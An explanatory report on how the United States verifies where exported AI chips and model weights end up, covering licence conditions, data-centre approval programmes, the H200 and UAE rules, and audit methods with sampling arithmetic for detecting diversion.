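# Verifying operational control of AI compute and model weights after export

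## What does it mean to control AI chips and model weights after export?

Export controls are government rules on which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave the country, who may receive them and for what purpose. Since 2022 the United States has applied such rules to the most powerful chips used for artificial intelligence, mainly because officials fear that China will use them for weapons design, military planning and surveillance. The rules work largely through licences. A seller names the buyer and the purpose and accepts certain conditions, and officials then allow or refuse the shipment. After shipment, the chips run for years in someone else's building, usually under another country's laws. Control after export concerns whether the promises made to get the licence are kept during those years, and how anyone would find out if they were not.

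### Chips, clusters, clouds and weights

An AI chip is a processor that performs a huge number of calculations at once, as training and running AI models requires. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia, which first built them for computer games. Only a few companies can manufacture such chips, and the chips depend on a special kind of memory that is also scarce (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). A server is a computer that holds several of these chips, often eight, along with memory, storage and network connections. Engineers wire many servers together into a cluster to work on one job, and a data centre is the building that supplies the power and cooling.

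The owner of a cluster is not always its user. A cloud provider rents out computing power over a network, and its customers, called tenants, can log in from another continent. The industry calls renting out raw computing power "infrastructure as a service".

Training uses computing power to adjust billions of numbers inside a model, called weights, until the model's output is good enough. Anyone with a usable copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without asking its developer.

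### What the law counts as an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, issues the licences and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover items with both civilian and military uses. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States, so sending a file abroad can count. A re-export is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* defines a transfer as a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country, so a company may carry out a transfer without moving its servers if it starts using them for a new purpose.

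An American-made item also stays under the EAR however many times its owners resell it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country)*. The US therefore keeps jurisdiction long after the sale, but it is difficult to see what happens to the item and act on it.

Almost every form also uses the terms "end user" and "end use". The Bureau of Industry and Security defines the end user, for licence applications, as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the item, not a forwarding agent or other intermediary. End use is what that person does with the item, but the formal definition, reproduced in the University of Arkansas at Little Rock's compliance glossary, is a detailed description of how the recipient *intends* to use it. Diversion means moving an item to a place, user or use that the authorities have not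 approved.

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced the first of the chip controls. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips, or computers containing them, to China, with a presumption of denial for most applications. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced a new test of performance density, meant to stop designers from evading the rules with chips that fell under the old limit. It also extended the presumption of denial to Macau and every country under a US arms embargo, and required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies with headquarters in those places. The bureau loosened its policy in January 2026, when it began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200 chip in China case by case. It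 tightened controls in November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) required licences for chips going to foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies from embargoed countries, and for most chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

### Compliance on paper and control in fact

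Formal compliance means meeting the written conditions of a licence or rule, as shown by documents, declarations and reports. Operational control is the ability to know, and if necessary change, where the exported items are, who uses them, what they run and whether they keep running. Either can exist without the other. An operator may miss a reporting deadline while every chip is where it should be, or may file all the required reports even though the chips were moved off-site months earlier.

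The second case can happen without forgery, because the system depends heavily on what each party knew at the time. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a sales chain that runs from Nvidia through server builders and a few large distributors to many scattered small resellers. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a reseller sells the chips on, unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller means to divert them. They must ask questions when a deal looks suspicious, and they may not deliberately avoid finding out. Still, chips can pass through four or five companies that all keep honest records and end up somewhere that none of those records mention.

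The new H200 licences for China show the same gap. They require sellers to identify downstream users and restrict resale and outside access. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) accept that these safeguards look like effective screening on paper, but doubt whether anyone can audit them once both the chips and the users are inside China.

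It helps to break operational control into five questions:

1. Where are the items?
2. Who holds them?
3. Who can log in?
4. What are those people running?
5. Who can stop it?

Avellar and Grunewald sort their checks into three groups, for location, user and use. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, add the power to modify or halt use over time. "User" also has to be split in two, since the party that holds a chip is often not the one using it. In its advice to data centres that want advance approval, the Bureau of Industry and Security notes that one company may own the building, another guard it, another own the chips, another run the network security, and yet another use the computing.

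### One data centre, five questions

In a hypothetical case, an operator in a third country that is friendly to the United States and under no embargo buys 10,000 licensed chips in 1,250 servers. The exporter's file on the operator contains what the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) encourages exporters to collect: the names of the buyer and end user, the location of their parent companies' headquarters, the installation address, a statement that the site has enough power and cooling, and an assurance that the operator does not train AI models for Chinese companies. Each document was accurate when signed. One tenant, a locally registered software firm, rents 8,000 of the chips.

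**Where are the chips?** The file gives an address, but some of the chips may have gone missing on the way from the port, and others may leave later. Operators also remove chips for legitimate reasons. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year because of faults. At that rate, the hypothetical operator would remove about 45 of its 10,000 chips a year, and a dishonest manager could record 45 working chips as failed and sell them. Electricity use offers a rough cross-check. If each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws a little over a kilowatt, the site needs more than 10 megawatts, which is also the size at which the BIS guidance recommends extra scrutiny. A building with a 3-megawatt supply cannot be running all 10,000 chips. But the power bill would not reveal the loss of 300, because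 the tenant's demand varies by more than that. Site visits can also mislead. In one 2026 case, US prosecutors allege that smugglers put serial-number stickers on dummy servers to deceive inspectors.

**Who holds them?** Suppose that in the seventh month an investment fund buys the operator's parent company. The fund's money comes from a firm on the Entity List, the US list of foreign parties that need a licence, usually refused, to receive American items. The chips have not moved and the operator has kept its name. The exporter checked the ownership before shipment, as it should have, and had no reason to check again. Avellar and Grunewald consider customer checks a good screen before export but say the checks cannot serve as continuous monitoring.

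**Who can log in?** The tenant is a real company with local directors, but it can sublet its capacity. If it passes some to a subsidiary of a Chinese AI developer, the operator still sees one customer that pays on time. The November 2026 rule applies above 12 million units of total processing performance, a score based on a chip's speed and the precision of its calculations, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If each chip in the example scores 15,000, the threshold is 800 chips, a tenth of what this tenant rents. An inspector could confirm that all 10,000 serial numbers are correct without detecting the sublet.

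**What are they running?** The tenant declared "commercial language software". The operator knows how much computing the tenant uses because it bills by usage, and Heim and Egan regard that amount as a useful sign of how large, and so how risky, a project might be. But it is weak evidence of the project's purpose. A translation model and a model for sorting intercepted military messages can use the same chips for the same number of hours, and a tenant can switch from one to the other. China's policy of fusing its civilian and military industries makes civilian and military uses even harder to distinguish. BIS said in 2022 that the policy obscures which items go to restricted uses and weakens controls that depend on a supplier's knowledge.

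**Who can stop it?** The operator can cut off the tenant at once. Heim and Egan based their case for regulating cloud services on this ability, since in 2023 they found no mechanism for influencing a chip after its sale. Engineers have since tried to develop one, but Nvidia's newer software can only report which country a chip is in and cannot disable it, according to Tang and Tran. The US government therefore has to get the operator or the host government to act. It can fine the operator, put it on the Entity List, block its next order, or ask the host government to step in. An operator that wants more American chips will probably comply. One that is party to the scheme, or whose own government tells it to refuse, can keep running the BIS-approved chips until they wear out.

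### Why weights are harder to hold than chips

The physical limits on chips help regulators monitor them. Regulators can count chips, which need electricity, cooling, spare parts and technicians. Each chip can be in only one place, so one that turns up in Shenzhen is missing from where it should be. Avellar and Grunewald suggest ordering owners to send in randomly chosen chips within a day or two, which an owner who has sold those chips could not do.

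No such test exists for weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. It fits on a portable drive, and a fast business connection of 10 gigabits per second could send it abroad in under fifteen minutes. Copying leaves the original in place, and the copy works just as well. An auditor who finds the licensed file intact on the licensed server therefore can't rule out copies elsewhere.

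The five questions apply differently to model weights. The weights may be in many places at once, and nobody can show that a list of those places is complete. Everyone with a copy fully holds the model and can retrain it or remove its safeguards. Deleting the authorised copy does not affect any others. A developer that keeps the weights on its own machines and sells access over the internet has much more control, close to that of the cloud provider, because it can see its customers and cut them off. Once it places the weights on hardware that others run, it depends on their security and good faith.

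A large model needs capable hardware to run at a useful speed, so limits on chips also limit what a thief can do with stolen weights. This protection is partial, because running a model for a modest number of users takes far less hardware than training it.

U.S. law currently treats AI chips and model weights very differently. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule abolished the export category for weights, as Morrison Foerster report. Meanwhile, the chip rules have grown longer almost every year.

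### Does control have to be perfect?

Many specialists would object that this account sets the bar too high. They say that a determined adversary can defeat any single check, and that no one judges customs or tax inspection by that standard. Avellar and Grunewald write that a check is useful as long as it makes evasion more expensive. A smuggler who has to set up shell companies, pay several middlemen, build dummy servers and risk prison will get fewer chips, later and at a higher price. The specialists Tang and Tran consulted about location signals held a similar view. A signal accurate only to a few hundred miles will not prove where a chip is, but a small agency can use it to decide which of many chips to ask about first.

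For chips, the objection is largely right, because quantity matters. Heim and Egan observe that a few advanced chips would give a Chinese user little it could not already get at home, and that the danger comes from accumulating many. A regime that lets 45 chips a year leak from the hypothetical data centre, but reliably catches the loss of 5,000, would achieve most of its purpose. It is less certain how much the added cost deters buyers. A state-backed buyer may be willing to pay several times the market price, and honest customers also bear some of the cost. Tang and Tran warn that each new layer of monitoring gives foreign buyers another reason to prefer chips that Washington does not control.

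The argument applies only partly to weights. Making the first theft harder can delay it, which is useful when a leading model may be outclassed within a year. But once weights are stolen, making more copies takes almost no effort, so no leak is small enough to tolerate, and nearly all the useful work has to be done before the first theft.

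## What do export licences require once the chips are abroad?

The Bureau of Industry and Security relies largely on the applicant's statements when it grants an export licence, and a false statement makes the licence void from the day of issue. The exporter is responsible for the licence conditions, except those aimed at another party, and must pass the conditions on in writing. The foreign buyer has to acknowledge them in writing only if the licence requires it.

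The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires an application for AI chips to include a purchase order and generally licenses no more chips than the order shows, according to its application instructions. The applicant must also describe the end use in detail ("research" is too vague). The application therefore establishes the buyer, quantity and purpose, but the rules on later changes are looser. Unless a licence condition requires it, nobody has to notify BIS when a buyer moves to another address in the same country. If the buyer changes hands, the exporter should apply for a new licence, but it can do so only if it learns of the sale. In the hypothetical data centre, a fund bought the operator's parent company in the seventh month, and the exporter might never have found out.

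Some sales need a licence because of who owns the buyer. The worldwide headquarters rule, in force since 17 November 2023, also bases the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licence requirement on the buyer's ultimate parent, so a seller needs a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia or Germany. The requirement remains fully in force, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, and BIS restated it in guidance in May 2026. The buyer supplies most of the evidence about its ownership, and the seller checks it before the sale. A site visit would add little, since an inspector in a server hall cannot see who owns the parent company. The requirement also depends on who receives the chips and does not cover those who only rent them. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access partly closes this gap.

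### Approving a data centre in advance

In October 2024 BIS tried vetting a data centre once and then letting exporters ship to it without a licence for each order. It calls a buyer approved in advance like this a validated end user (VEU). An older version of the programme covered companies in China and India. *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (Federal Register, 2024) set out the new version for data centres, which was open to operators in most countries where exports needed a licence, but not in embargoed ones.

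An applicant had to give BIS a list of its current and potential customers, unless the law prevented it, and disclose its links with governments, armed forces and sanctioned organisations. It had to describe how it would guard the building and the network, which employees would have access, and how much computing each end use would need. A senior person had to sign a statement binding the company to the terms and agreeing to visits by American officials. The operator's government also had to assure the US government that the technology would stay safe and secure. A committee of officials from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy reviewed the application. The committee must vote unanimously to approve an applicant, but can withdraw approval by majority vote.

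After approval, the operator had to report to BIS every six months on four things:

- its current stock of controlled items
- when the items arrived and who received them
- how it was using the computing power
- who its customers were and what they were doing with it

BIS could ask to see the records behind these reports and review them on site. The operator needed separate permission to transfer chips to anyone else, even in the same country. It also had to tell BIS promptly about any important change to the information in its application, which would include a new owner.

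These terms go much further than an ordinary licence, because the operator has to repeat its claims and officials can inspect the site. But the operator still writes the reports, so BIS can learn that an inventory is wrong only if someone counts the chips, and the rule sets no timetable for visits. The reporting dates also leave long gaps. If chips left the building on 2 January, the first report that should show them missing would be due on 15 July. And if a tenant sublet to a Chinese developer, the customer list would show the tenant's name and whatever description of its work the tenant had given the operator.

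BIS shortened the reports in January 2025. The current text no longer requires a description of how anyone uses the computing power, and it requires a customer list from only one class of operator.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) appears not to have approved any data centre under the programme. In May 2026 its public list of validated end users had five entries, all from the older programme: the Chinese operations of AMD, Applied Materials, Boeing and Lam Research, and General Electric in India. The list may be missing recent approvals, because a company can hold an approval letter before BIS updates it, as the law firm Nixon Peabody's *New Data Center Validated End User Authorization* (2024) points out. BIS had expected only about ten applications.

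### The security baseline of January 2025

The data-centre programme lasted barely three months in its original form. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, rebuilt the programme and revised the controls on advanced chips to require a licence almost everywhere in the world. It also created two kinds of approved operator. Companies from the United States and a group of close allies could get one approval covering data centres in many countries. Companies from elsewhere, except embargoed countries, had to apply separately for each country.

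Both kinds of approval came with limits on quantity. A company with the broader approval could put no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the allied group, and no more than 7 percent in any one country there. American companies with this approval also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. A company with a national approval had a ceiling in each country, rising to about 5 billion units of total processing performance by 2027, or around 340,000 chips at 15,000 units each, as in the earlier example. The company also had to explain how it could show that its chips had not left the country, for instance by timing signals to nearby secure servers.

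The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* required an approved operator to meet FedRAMP High, the security standard the US government applies to cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to certify this every year. The core server areas could have no windows, and the site needed either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. The operator also had to vet everyone with unescorted access, keep a chain of custody for chips in transit, and report any theft or loss on the way within 30 days.

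Some of these terms directly addressed problems in the hypothetical data centre. Twice a year the operator had to count the chips in each building and account for any it had lost, broken, moved or resold. These counts would have recorded the roughly 45 failed chips a year, although a manager could still have lied about why they were missing. The operator also had to disclose almost any ownership stake held by investors from embargoed countries or by firms on the Entity List, so it would have found it hard to omit the fund that bought the parent company.

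BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before most companies had to start complying. The security baseline was not due to apply until 15 January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). But BIS left the rule's text in the regulations, where it remained in late August 2026. Anyone who reads only the regulations could therefore easily assume that foreign data centre operators are carrying out the detailed duties set out there.

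### Nvidia's H200 in China

The January 2026 rule for China applies its firmest checks before shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips roughly as powerful as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, or less powerful. Eligible chips must have a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

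The new policy covers only shipments from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS will still presumptively deny licence applications for re-exports and for sales to Chinese companies' sites in other countries. A Chinese firm therefore has a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one it owns in Singapore.

The total processing performance of a product's exports to China may be no more than half of what the maker has shipped to American customers for use in the United States since the product's launch. If Nvidia had sold 600,000 H200s to those customers, it could send up to 300,000 to China. The exporter must also certify that the sales will not delay any American order or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. BIS can check much of this against sales and shipping records without sending anyone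 abroad.

An independent laboratory must test the chips in the United States before every shipment leaves. The laboratory must have its headquarters there and no financial stake in the deal. It can test a sample, as long as it chooses the sample itself. This is a strong check that the chips are no more powerful than the licence application states, but it provides no evidence about what happens to them in China.

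**The buyer and its customers.** The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and that no prohibited party will get remote access. It must describe to BIS the site's physical security and the buyer's know-your-customer (KYC) procedures, which check who the buyer's own customers are. It must also list the intended remote users that are located, or have a parent company, in China, Russia, Iran or five other named countries. A buyer that is a cloud provider must agree to limits on transferring models trained on the chips.

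The exporter certifies all this but knows little of it first-hand. A cloud company in Beijing collects names from its tenants and passes them to the exporter, which passes them to BIS. If a tenant lies, the exporter can unknowingly certify false information.

BIS has committed to routinely confirming that relevant parts of the certificates are accurate, using whatever methods it considers appropriate. It could also add conditions to individual licences. But the rule does not require regular reports after delivery or updates to the list of remote users, and it gives American officials no specific right to visit the site. The 2024 programme for data centres in friendlier countries included both regular reports and a right to visit, so BIS formally required more ongoing evidence from an operator in Saudi Arabia, for example, than it now requires from one in China.

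### The Gulf, with and without licences

In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates agreed to cooperate on AI and semiconductors. That November the US Commerce Department approved chip sales to two AI companies, G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia, on condition that both met strict security and reporting requirements. The announcement did not set out those requirements, including how often the companies had to report and whether American officials could inspect their sites.

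For some UAE buyers the licence itself disappeared in July 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) named three groups that could receive advanced chips without one from 10 July:

- UAE government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces
- G42 and a related company, Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

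Other buyers in the UAE still need a licence, including state-owned companies and government contractors that are not on the list. G42 and Core42 are on the list, but their authorisation expires on 6 April 2027. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply again to keep it.

BIS mostly cited the alliance as its reason, including military cooperation against Iran, trade, and more than $1 trillion of UAE investment in the United States. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, likewise linked the change to the UAE's growing role in Washington's strategy toward Iran. BIS also praised the UAE's own export controls and said that it works closely with the local authorities. It did not cite any new way to check where the chips are or who uses them.

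Other companies can ask to join the list through a less demanding process than the one for data centres under the 2024 programme. The Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy departments have no formal vote, although each has a veto in the committee that approves validated end users.

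### What remains when the licence goes

Exporters selling to the listed UAE buyers must still screen for sanctions and prohibited end uses and keep records. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) also advises them to verify that the final recipient and every end user are on the list, not just the purchaser. Separate licence requirements for weapons-related and other restricted uses still apply to listed buyers. The chips also stay under American jurisdiction, so G42 would need permission to transfer them to an unlisted firm in Dubai. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE.

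The exemption removes the official review of each order, the limit on quantity and the document that would carry any special conditions. The list gives no address for G42 or Core42 and does not require either to report on its chips. An officer who visited a G42 data centre could count the chips but would have no licensed total to compare them with, and would have to work out the expected number from exporters' shipping records.

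The exemption probably also affects chips that arrived earlier. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) general licensing rules, once an item no longer needs a licence, the conditions on earlier shipments lapse, including those the foreign buyer agreed to. On a plain reading, any reporting duties in G42's earlier chip licences ended on 10 July 2026, unless a contract or an agreement between the two governments keeps them in force. The clause does not provide for restoring them if G42 loses its status in 2027. BIS can still punish earlier violations. The data-centre VEU programme has a similar clause, but under it BIS keeps the right to review records of the earlier shipments.

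There is a reasonable case for treating the listed companies differently. Microsoft and Google have staff and property within reach of American courts, and they would risk losing far more than a chip order if they cheated. BIS will also have more power over G42 if it becomes an American company. But the threat of punishment works best when violations are likely to be noticed, and BIS now gets less regular information about these chips than it would under a licence with reporting conditions.

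### Which conditions can anyone check?

The table sorts the main conditions by how an outsider could test them. Some conditions that a visit could test come from rules that BIS does not enforce or has apparently never applied to a data centre.

| Condition | Where it applies | Who vouches for it | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Checkable at shipment** | | | |
| Quantity matches the purchase order | Ordinary AI chip licences | Exporter | Each licence |
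| Chips are no more powerful than stated | H200-class chips for China | Independent US laboratory | Every shipment, by sample |
| Volume is within half of US sales | H200-class chips for China | Exporter | Each application |
| Recipient and declared end users are on the approved list | Licence-free chips for the UAE | Exporter | Each shipment |
| **Checkable later by visit** | | | |
| Chips are still in the data centre | Data Center VEU; no listed approvals by May 2026 | Operator | Every six months, with visits on request |
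| Building and network meet the security baseline | AI Diffusion Rule; not enforced | Outside assessor | Every year |
| Site has the physical security described | H200-class chips for China | Buyer, through the exporter | Once; the rule gives no specific right to visit |
| **Resting mainly on the buyer's word** | | | |
| Ultimate parent is not in an embargoed country | Sales worldwide, since 2023 | Buyer, with company registers as a partial check | Before the sale |
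| Remote customers are the ones listed | H200-class chips for China | Buyer, through the exporter | Once, with the application |
| Customers use the computing as described | Data Center VEU, 2024 version only | Operator, relying on its customers | Every six months |
| No military or weapons use | All of these rules, in varying terms | Buyer, usually through the exporter | At application or sale |

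## How can an auditor confirm that exported chips are where they should be?

An auditor can check whether exported chips are still in the building named in the export licence by going there and comparing the chips with a list. A large data centre holds thousands of chips inside running servers, so the auditor has to examine a sample instead of opening every server. The reliability of this check depends on how closely the auditor looks and how accurate the list is.

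Avellar and Grunewald describe five methods that rely mainly on people: tracing documents, visiting the site, watching it through fixed cameras, directing a video tour, and asking owners to send in chips.

### Following the paperwork

To trace chips through documents, an auditor picks some at random and follows each one from the manufacturer to its final building. The auditor first compares the export licence, the purchase order, the invoice, the end-use statement and the electronic filing the exporter made before shipment, which should all agree on the parties, quantities and destinations. The auditor then checks the records of the journey, such as the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill or bill of lading (which lists the cargo and the companies involved) and the warehouse's log of what arrived. If the invoice lists 1,250 servers and the warehouse logged 1,200, the auditor has to find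 out what happened to the other 50 servers and the 400 chips inside them.

Tracing chips through documents is cheap, and software can do much of the reading. But many of the documents are only the buyer's own statements, which need corroboration, according to NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024). Records from a carrier or customs office are better evidence, but the auditor may need a foreign government's help to get them. For example, Malaysia's trade minister said in March 2025 that the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country (Fortune, 2025). Avellar and Grunewald conclude that tracing is most useful for the narrower job of confirming that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries do not sell directly to prohibited customers.

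Trade records can also expose smuggling routes. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Chinese universities and research institutes in the same investigation paid about $30,000 a chip. At that price, the 50 shipments held about 450 chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025 alone. If both figures are roughly right, these records revealed about one smuggled chip in a thousand.

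### Visiting the site

BIS calls its own visits end-use checks. A specialist in Washington selects a shipment, asks the exporter for the licence, the invoice and if possible a picture of the goods, and notifies the foreign government or the company. An officer then visits and recommends a rating of favourable, unfavourable or unverified (meaning the officer could not complete the check). Without the paperwork, the officer has little to compare the equipment with. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which looked at controls on Russia and Belarus, found that 111 of 157 checks lacked supporting records in the bureau's official system.

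Avellar and Grunewald propose a more detailed visit for AI chips. The operator would first submit its licence, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and delivery logs. Inspectors would then choose chips at random, read the serial numbers on the devices, compare them with the operator's equipment database and take photographs stamped with the time and place. They would also confirm who is showing them around, test that the machines work and look for tampered labels, to guard against dummy servers like those alleged in the Super Micro smuggling case. A powered-on chip could provide stronger proof by signing a message with the secret key inside it.

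Physically inspecting a chip can also reveal tampering. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for verifying rules on AI training, accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's electronic protections. But most such attacks leave damage that the owner would struggle to hide from a later inspection.

A site visit shows only which chips were there that day. Tom's Hardware reports that in some American cases smugglers took chips out of servers after an inspection. Surprise visits would make this riskier for smugglers, but American officials abroad often have to arrange access in advance.

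Sellers can also inspect. Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would keep checking customers' sites after shipment (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*). A seller has good records of what it shipped, but it also hopes to sell the customer more chips, so its findings need an independent check.

### Watching by video

Fixed cameras can cover the time between visits. In Avellar and Grunewald's design, the operator installs the cameras and the auditor watches the video through an encrypted connection. Each camera has a digital certificate that identifies it as the source of the video. Each is also in view of another camera, which would record anyone who tampered with it.

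The main worry is fake video, since AI can now generate a convincing live scene of a data centre. To make faking harder, the auditor can ask staff to do something unexpected on camera. Operators could also add laser scanners that detect movement across a virtual boundary around the equipment, so a cheat would have to fool the cameras and the scanners at once. Genuine video of a rack can show that nobody has removed a server, but it cannot show which chips the servers contain.

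In a video walkthrough, an employee carries a camera and follows the auditor's directions. The auditor might ask the employee to go to a certain rack, open a server, show a serial number and hold up a code the auditor has just made up. This method suits buildings where fixed cameras are impractical, and it lets the auditor choose a sample on the spot. But the auditor cannot handle the machine and has to rely on an employee of the inspected company to do so.

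### Asking for the chip back

Avellar and Grunewald's random return request requires the owner to send the chip to an inspector, with a deadline of a day or two. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes how this could work. Every two weeks, BIS would draw serial numbers from a central register and tell the owners to mail those chips to a nearby American trade office. Staff there would check the chip's identity, look for tampering, examine the shipping receipt and send the chip back within a day or two. If a chip failed to arrive, BIS could investigate its current and previous owners, visit the site or temporarily block further exports to the owner.

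CNAS estimated the cost at about $200 per inspection, plus nearly $11 million a year for staff, equipment and replacement chips to lend out. Some owners may prefer this to a visit, because they can remove any storage devices first and keep foreign officials out of the building.

The method works only if the deadline is too short for an owner to bring a chip back from a prohibited country. Such a deadline is easier to set when that country is on another continent than when it is a short flight away. Office staff must also be able to recognise a replica or a chip carrying another chip's serial number. Avellar and Grunewald would start with a few high-risk locations, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, because each office needs secure storage and trained staff.

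### How do the methods compare?

Avellar and Grunewald rate a method "established" if it is already in use, for export controls or in another field, and "relatively established" if it would need some adaptation.

| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | Established | High | Invasive |
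| Fixed-camera video | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for set-up only |
| Auditor-directed walkthrough | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return requests | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |

A method is rated high for effectiveness if shell companies, smuggling brokers and well-funded, state-backed buyers would all find it hard to evade. A sophisticated cheat could get around a medium-rated method, and a cheat with moderate resources could defeat a low-rated method alone. The authors based these ratings on their own judgement and did not test the methods.

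Other specialists disagree with some of them. Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whose team asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Of the methods in the table that the team assessed, only physical inspection met all four criteria. Video and mail-in inspections did not meet the security criterion.

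The sharpest disagreement is over return requests, which Avellar and Grunewald rate as highly as a site visit. That seems too generous for a programme in its early years. The rating depends on staff being trained well enough to catch the replicas and swapped serial numbers the two warn about, and their offices have never done this work. CSET's team also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and automated location checks found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every one. The team still recommends visits as a supplement, especially to follow up a suspicion.

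### How many chips does an auditor need to check?

Suppose that a share *f* of the chips on a list is missing. If an auditor picks one at random, the chance that it is present is 1 − *f*. The chance that *n* randomly chosen chips are all present is about (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one gap is:

**1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ**

If 500 of the hypothetical operator's 10,000 chips are missing, *f* is 5 percent and 59 checks give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 100 are missing, *f* is 1 percent and the auditor needs 299 checks for the same chance. The size of the data centre hardly matters if the missing share stays the same, so with 5 percent missing, 59 checks are enough for 10,000 chips or a million.

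The formula applies only if the auditor chooses the chips and the operator does not know the choice in advance. With advance notice, the operator could borrow the chosen chips from elsewhere.

CNAS used the same arithmetic to plan a worldwide programme. If there are *S* chips in the world and an auditor wants a probability *p* of detecting the loss of *N* of them, the number of checks is:

**ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *N*/*S*)**

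If 10,000 out of a million chips were missing, an auditor would need to check 229 chips at random to have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one missing. To reach that confidence within any six-month period, BIS would need to make about 460 checks a year, or roughly one for every 2,000 chips. If the world's stock grew to 10 million and BIS still wanted to detect a loss of 10,000, the missing share would fall from 1 percent to 0.1 percent and the number of checks would rise about tenfold.

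A programme of this size is good at detecting large-scale smuggling worldwide but weak at policing any one site. If one chip in 2,000 were sampled each year, the hypothetical operator would get about five requests. Those requests would have a 23 percent chance of exposing it if it had sold 500 chips and a 97 percent chance if it had sold 5,000. This level of detection may be enough if the aim is to stop China from building large clusters with smuggled chips. CNAS suggests sending more requests to riskier owners.

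Grunewald estimates in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* that about 70 site inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, provided that inspectors visited sites with more chips more often. The inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year, or roughly $3,000 each. Far fewer visits are needed than if each covered a single chip, but the estimate assumes that inspectors would notice missing chips.

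### When a substitute passes the check

The formula so far assumes that an auditor who picks a missing chip always notices. A dishonest operator may have put something in its place. Let *q* be the chance that the auditor recognises a substitute when examining it. Each check now exposes the fraud with probability *f* × *q*, and the formula becomes:

**1 − (1 − *fq*)ⁿ**

If 5 percent of the chips are missing and the auditor recognises one substitute in five, *fq* is 1 percent. The auditor then needs 299 checks, the same number as if 1 percent were missing and every gap were obvious. The table gives the number of checks needed for a 95 percent chance of exposing the fraud at the hypothetical data centre.

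| Chips missing out of 10,000 | Auditor recognises every substitute | Recognises half | Recognises one in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 59 | 119 | 299 |
| 300 | 99 | 199 | 498 |
| 100 | 299 | 598 | 1,497 |

Making each check five times as likely to succeed therefore helps about as much as making five times as many checks, and it may take less time. CNAS expects an inspector to spend less than ten minutes on a mailed-in chip. At ten minutes each, 59 chips would take about ten hours and 299 would take about fifty. Even at half an hour each, 59 chips would take only about thirty hours.

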